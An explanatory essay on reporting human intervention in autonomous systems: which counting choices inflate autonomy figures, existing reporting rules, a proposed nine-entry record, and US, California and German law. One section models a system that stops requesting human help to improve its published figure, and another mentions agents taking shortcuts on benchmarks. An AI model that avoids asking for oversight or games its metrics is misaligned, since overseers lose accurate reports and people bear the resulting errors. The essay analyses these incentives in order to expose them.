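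Levels of autonomy don't require a formula, but like the SAE levels for cars, they don't reflect how often people help. For example, *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems for chemistry by the largest cycle of work they can reliably complete without "mandatory human intervention".

### Which choices inflate a figure most

The table ranks some choices by how much they improve the invented fleet's figures. The numbers come from illustrative assumptions, so they are not estimates for real robots.

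| Choice | Change in the figure | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Count only safety-relevant takeovers, not all help during the run | 2.3 → 125 hours between interventions | 55 |
| Count time spent helping, not standby | 13.8 → 2.4 minutes of labour per robot-hour | 5.8 |
| Report the longest gap between takeovers, not the mean | 12.5 → 52 hours | 4.2 |
| Move most robots to the easy route | 12.5 → 35 hours between takeovers | 2.8 |
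| Leave out later corrections | 16% → 11% of deliveries with help | 1.5 |
| Keep the clock running during slow rescues | 25 → 29.5 hours between recoveries | 1.2 |

The effect of leaving out interventions depends on what else the company counts. If it counts only takeovers, leaving out the 36 routine ones improves the figure tenfold. If it also counts recoveries and answered advice, leaving out the same 36 takeovers lowers the total from 220 to 184, which improves the figure by a fifth. Most real fleets probably have many more small interventions than serious ones, so I expect the first row to stay near the top in their logs too, but the order of the other rows could easily change.

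The effects rank differently in real cases. The largest among the examples here came from counting idle time at the fusion reactor, which multiplied the figure by 43. The next largest came from Presto counting only interventions by restaurant staff, which understated the share of orders with human help at least twentyfold (5 percent or less instead of 100 percent). Leaving out minor interventions at the reactor multiplied the figure by 2.7, and quoting the longest gap there, 15 days, instead of the mean would have multiplied it by 2.6. In the forest, measuring by time instead of distance roughly halved the share of human control. These factors come from different machines and jobs, so they show how large each effect can be rather than how large it usually is.

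The effects of these choices can also multiply. If Staniaszek and colleagues had counted all 16 interventions and only the hours on missions, they would have reported 1.2 hours between interventions instead of 140. These figures differ by a factor of about 115, which happens to match the difference between the first and last rows of the invented log.

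## What a comparable report would have to state

The delivery fleet's figures for the time between events ranged from about one hour to 125 hours, but anyone with its log could calculate all of them. Companies rarely publish such logs, and no general standard requires them to. But several fields have rules for reporting some kinds of human help, and a fuller record could build on those rules.

### Rules that cover part of the record

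Researchers who study how people react to robots often have a hidden operator control the robot while participants believe it is acting by itself. The operator is called a wizard, after *The Wizard of Oz*. In 2012, the roboticist Laurel Riek reviewed 54 such experiments and found that only about 4 percent reported measuring the wizard's errors. She proposed guidelines under which researchers would report how many wizards they used, who they were, and what training and instructions they had. A company that films a teleoperated robot could report the same details in a few lines. But the guidelines cover the operator rather than each action, so a study could follow them without reporting how many minutes the wizard was in control.

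In a self-driving laboratory, machines run chemical experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2024, the chemical engineers Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani proposed that these laboratories report their running time with and without human assistance separately. They also proposed separating what a laboratory had demonstrated from what it could do in theory. Suppose a reagent spoils after two days, but the machines can run for a month if somebody keeps replacing it. The laboratory would report two days unassisted and a month assisted. These figures don't show how much work the assistance took, because replacing a bottle and rebuilding a pump both end the unassisted period.

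For driverless vehicles, the closest equivalent is the 2023 guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), which separates remote advice from remote driving. Aurora led the work on these definitions, according to Interiano. The guidance also covers staff training and how to respond when an event triggers a request. When TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against this guidance, the auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre watching training and daily operations. Waymo believes it is the first company to have such an audit.

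Aurora and Waymo both state that they follow the guidance, but neither publishes how often its staff help, so the guidance evidently doesn't require companies to publish a rate. The audit is useful evidence about the kind of help Waymo's agents give, but a fleet could pass it however often its cars received advice.

In mathematics, the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia proposed "human-AI interaction cards" in 2026. A card documents the main exchanges between people and the AI that led to a result, so readers can see whether a person supplied an idea or only the question. For Erdős problem 728, a card would have shown Barreto's second request, which the phrase "solved autonomously" leaves out. A card does not have to show how many other problems people had tried, or how long experts spent reading wrong answers.

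Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems that advise doctors, researchers should report when and why users departed from the AI's recommendations, along with any errors, malfunctions and changes to the system during the study. In a robotaxi, a human advises the car, so the equivalent would be to report how often the car rejected that advice. However, DECIDE-AI assumes that a clinician is in charge throughout, so it has no measure of how long a system works without one.

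Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents on nine benchmarks with a single harness, compares their costs and automatically analyses their logs for shortcuts. The shared harness makes scores easier to compare, but the results don't include the human work before and after each run.

### A minimum record

Combining these rules, and filling the gaps between them, gives a record with nine entries.

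| Entry | What the publisher would state |
|---|---|
| Task and conditions | What the system had to do, where, with which tools and after what preparation |
| Exposure | Active hours, distance and tasks, with idle time listed separately |
| Human inputs | When each one came, its kind, who started it, how long it took and what it changed |
| Standby | How many people were on duty per machine, including those who never had to act |
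| Attempts | All runs, including failed, discarded and unpublished ones, and the rule for stopping |
| Success | What counted as success and who decided |
| Rework | Corrections after the run and the time they took |
| Uncertainty | The number of events behind each rate, and a range |
| Verification | Who compared the log with other evidence |

The first entry has to be specific enough to show where the system's job ended. Li and colleagues, for instance, put chemistry agents that revise their plans using computer calculations on a lower level than agents that use physical experiments. An agent that relies on calculations may run for a week without help, but someone else still has to make the molecule.

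The entry for human inputs needs the most detail, including how long each input lasted. In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. According to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. The police officer who moved a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting took about a minute and a half. A count would record one recovery in each case, although the first took about 20 times as long. Neither officer worked for the company, so the record also has to cover help from outsiders.

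"Who started it" separates requested help, which the system requested, from imposed help, which a person started without a request. A Waymo car's query about a school bus is requested help, and a Tesla safety monitor's call for a remote operator is imposed help.

Four categories would probably be enough to describe the effect of a human input: it changed nothing, confirmed the system's plan, changed the plan or ended the run. A reader who counts only changes as interventions can then ignore the first two.

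An auditor could verify the log without reading all of it, by picking 300 hours of operation at random and comparing the recordings with the log. If none of those hours contains unlogged help, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all hours do, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This works only if the recordings show the people as well as the machine, since a camera pointed at a robot's hands would miss an engineer who pauses the conveyor belt.

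### Why one score is not enough

A publisher could combine these entries into a single autonomy score, but it would have to decide how much each kind of help matters. Suppose two robot fleets each run for 1,000 hours. Fleet A needs 10 on-site recoveries and 100 remote answers, and fleet B needs 2 recoveries and 400 answers. Which fleet scores higher depends on how much a recovery counts relative to an answer.

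| Weight of one recovery | Fleet A | Fleet B | Looks more independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers | 10 × 20 + 100 = 300 | 2 × 20 + 400 = 440 | A |
| 60 answers | 10 × 60 + 100 = 700 | 2 × 60 + 400 = 520 | B |

The ranking changes when a recovery weighs as much as 37.5 answers, and the right weight depends on who is using the measure. A weight of 60 makes sense for a company that pays by the minute if a recovery takes half an hour and an answer takes half a minute. A city concerned about blocked pavements might give answers no weight, while someone studying how well the robots understand their surroundings might weight every input equally.

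If a report gives the separate counts, readers can calculate a score that suits their purpose. They can't work out the counts from a score alone, because a score of 700 could come from 10 recoveries and 100 answers or from no recoveries and 700 answers.

### Three public cases

The next table applies the minimum record to three well-documented cases. "Blank" means the company or laboratory has not published the information in a usable form.

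| Entry | Waymo's service, February 2026 | Figure's livestream, May 2026 | METR's time-horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | Rides in six US cities | Sorting small packages on a looped belt | Self-contained computer tasks |
| Exposure | Over 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week | 200 hours and 249,560 packages | Six runs of each task |
| Human inputs | Advice, within seconds on average; number and effect blank | No teleoperation, by Figure's account; repairs blank | None during a run; hours of preparation blank |
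| Standby | About 70 remote agents for over 3,000 vehicles; road crews blank | Blank | Staff fix faults between runs; hours blank |
| Attempts | Unfinished rides blank | One run, announced in advance; rehearsals blank | All six runs count |
| Success | Blank for rides | Figure decided, without defining "failure" | METR scores the runs and reviews suspicious ones |
| Rework | Vehicle recoveries blank | Misplaced packages went round again; number blank | Outside the test |
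| Uncertainty | Blank for remote help | Blank | Range published |
| Verification | Auditor checked the kind of help, not the amount | Public video only | METR does not build the models, and outsiders have reanalysed its data |

All three publish the task and the exposure, which are also the entries that make a system look impressive, but none publishes the total amount of human work. METR's column has the fewest blanks, partly because a benchmark is easier to document than a taxi service and partly because measurement is METR's whole purpose.

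A ride and a package are different jobs, so even a complete table wouldn't show whether Waymo's cars are more autonomous than Figure's robots. Only the entries measured in human time could be compared across the columns. If all three published the minutes of help and standby per hour of machine work, a reader could at least see which relied most on people. The other entries are more useful for comparing similar systems, such as two robotaxi fleets in the same city.

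### Trade secrets

Companies that withhold their figures usually cite trade secrets, as several did when they refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff help. In its reply, Waymo also listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, yet the same letter gives the numbers of agents on duty and vehicles, so anyone can work out the ratio. Waymo apparently published the number of agents to show how few it needs, which suggests that disclosing such figures is not always as harmful as the trade secret objection implies.

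The companies object mainly to publication. Waymo declined to share its data in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections", Aurora offered a private briefing, and Tesla was willing to discuss alternatives that protect its secrets. A regulator could address this objection by collecting the full record in confidence and publishing only part of it.

A company could, for example, publish the rate in bands. For remote answers that change a vehicle's plan, the bands might be fewer than 1 per 1,000 miles, 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and more than 100. This would show the public whether a fleet gets such help every few miles or every few thousand, without giving competitors the exact rate.

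Bands hide some real changes and exaggerate others. A company that cuts its rate from 90 to 11 stays in the same band, while one that goes from 11 to 9 moves to a better one. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the exact numbers two years later, when they would be worth less to competitors. Confidential filing has a larger drawback because outsiders can't check the figures for mistakes or use them to question a company's plans, as Consumer Watchdog did with Google's.

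### Differences and cost

May Mobility objects that the numbers "aren't comparable." This is a good argument against ranking companies by a single rate, but a weak one against publishing a record of human inputs. If companies stated the kind and effect of each input, readers could apply the same definition of an intervention to all of them, even if the companies didn't agree on one.

Lassiter and Bent describe a similar problem with the word "agent". Researchers may use it for systems with very different abilities, which makes test results hard to compare or reproduce. A shared definition would help, but a detailed description of each system would help even without one.

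The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objects to an early version of a California bill for imposing rigid rules instead of performance-based standards. The objection is weaker against a duty to report human help, because such a duty doesn't set how many advisers a company employs or what they may do, and a regulator that wants to judge performance needs data on it.

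Cost is a weaker objection for robotaxi companies, because they already collect much of the data. All seven told Markey that they log or record remote assistance. May Mobility keeps a database of interactions, Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve a request, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Waymo breaks its request rate down by city and time of day, and scores its agents on correctness and handling time. Waymo could therefore fill in much of the "human inputs" row from existing records, including how often the advice was wrong.

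The work of reporting is more of a concern for a small robotics laboratory or a team that publishes a benchmark. Software can record takeovers and approvals automatically, but somebody has to write down the hours spent preparing a task or mending a gripper. A short version would still be useful, such as six lines under a robot video giving the number of takes, the people in the room, any remote control, the resets, the playback speed and who chose the objects.

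### The risk of teaching systems not to ask

The most serious objection is Koopman's, that pressure to reduce requests for help could make systems less safe.

Suppose a wrong decision costs a company as much as 100 answers from a human adviser who is always right. The company's system should then ask the adviser whenever its chance of a wrong decision is above 1 percent. Now suppose each request also worsens the company's published figure, and the company counts that as a loss equal to the cost of four more answers. Each request then counts as five answers instead of one, so the threshold rises to 5 percent.

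Consider 1,000 situations in which the system has a 3 percent chance of being wrong:

cost of asking every time = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 answers

cost of never asking = 1,000 × 3% × 100 = 3,000 answers

The system no longer requests human input in these situations, because 3 percent is below the new threshold. The published figure improves, but the system makes about 30 wrong decisions and the total cost triples.

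A company has this incentive even if nobody publishes the rate, because every request that reaches an adviser also takes staff time. Waymo uses its forecasts of requests to plan staffing. A company that is short of advisers can save money by raising the threshold.

Separate counts for requested and imposed help would make the problem easier to see. The figures below are invented.

| Per 10,000 hours | First year | Second year |
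|---|---|---|
| Requested help | 400 | 100 |
| Imposed help | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 440 | 170 |

The 61 percent fall in the total may overstate the improvement. People stepped in unasked 75 percent more often, perhaps because the system had stopped requesting help when it needed it. A regulator or customer who saw both rows would know to investigate.

The comparison works only if people monitor the system. Waymo's agents don't monitor its cars between requests, so they would rarely intervene without being asked, and people would notice a car's failure to ask only when something went wrong. The record for such a fleet therefore needs a third count, of errors that people discovered afterwards. Reviewers could also take a random sample of the decisions a system made alone and judge how many it should have asked about.

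Similarly, it is an improvement for a software agent to ask fewer questions only if rework doesn't rise. A publisher could report the share of finished tasks that people had to correct because the agent had guessed instead of asking.

### What the law requires so far

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The closest thing to a new reporting requirement is a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to record how quickly their technicians reach a vehicle and how they respond to crashes, immobilizations, obstructions, fleetwide failures and requests from emergency officials. Companies must send these records to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every quarter, and the department must publish summary statistics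 for each company. The law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

SB 1246 will fill in part of the "rework" row for Waymo, since it covers recoveries. Senator Cortese, who wrote it, cites the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when about 1,500 Waymo vehicles reportedly stalled and emergency workers waited up to 53 minutes to get through to a company. The new records should show such delays.

The count excludes routine remote advice. The law requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions they expect, so each company will need to estimate that number but doesn't have to publish it. The enacted text does not contain the minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles that GovBuddy's summary mentions. Under that minimum, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would have needed 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70.

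A federal bill would go further. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a House version in July 2025, and Markey introduced the Senate version in January 2026, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* would require monthly mileage by county, road type and software version, and a report on every "unplanned stoppage event". Such events include a car stopping in a travel lane and being unable to proceed without retrieval, manual intervention or "the assistance of a remote operator". The last phrase would apparently cover cars that start moving again on remote advice, which California's definition of an immobilization leaves out.

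For each stoppage, the company would have to describe any intervention it made and report how many seconds passed from the start of the stoppage to the intervention, and from the start to the end. If the company stepped in after 120 seconds and the car left after 300, for example, a reader could see that the car waited two minutes for help and took another three to get going. The report would be public and machine-readable.

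The bill has gaps too. It wouldn't require companies to report cases where a car receives advice before it has to stop. It covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but doesn't require companies to count ordinary takeovers by the driver, so a company could publish millions of miles for such a system without publishing how often humans corrected it. congress.wiki (2026) records no progress on the bill since its introduction.

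Markey also announced a bill specifically about remote operators. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the bill would set standards for their location, their qualifications and the delay in their connection to vehicles, with "robust reporting requirements". If those requirements include the number and effect of remote sessions, the companies would have to report the figures they withheld from him.

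A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), although that title suggests the whole House had passed it. The bill would leave data collection standards to a committee of industry, labour and safety representatives, which would also recommend how many trucks one remote person may be responsible for.

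One provision would help measure standby sooner by counting the time a remote or fallback driver spends monitoring an automated truck as driving time under the limits on drivers' working hours. A company would then have to track those hours even on days when nobody intervened, though the public might never see them.

The definitions also remain unsettled. The truck bill refers to "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", but under the AVSC guidance a remote assistant performs none of that task. Peters and colleagues report that the bill otherwise takes key terms from the SAE standard, which makes the same distinction as the guidance. Koopman would probably welcome the bill's wording, but a company could argue that none of its staff fit the description.

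Another federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could weaken state reporting rules. The bill, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). California might still be able to collect its reports, depending on the final wording. Any of these bills that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

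Germany already requires some of the missing data to be recorded. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store the number and times of the alternative manoeuvres that the remote supervisor approved, and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The federal motor transport authority can demand them, but the keeper doesn't have to publish them.
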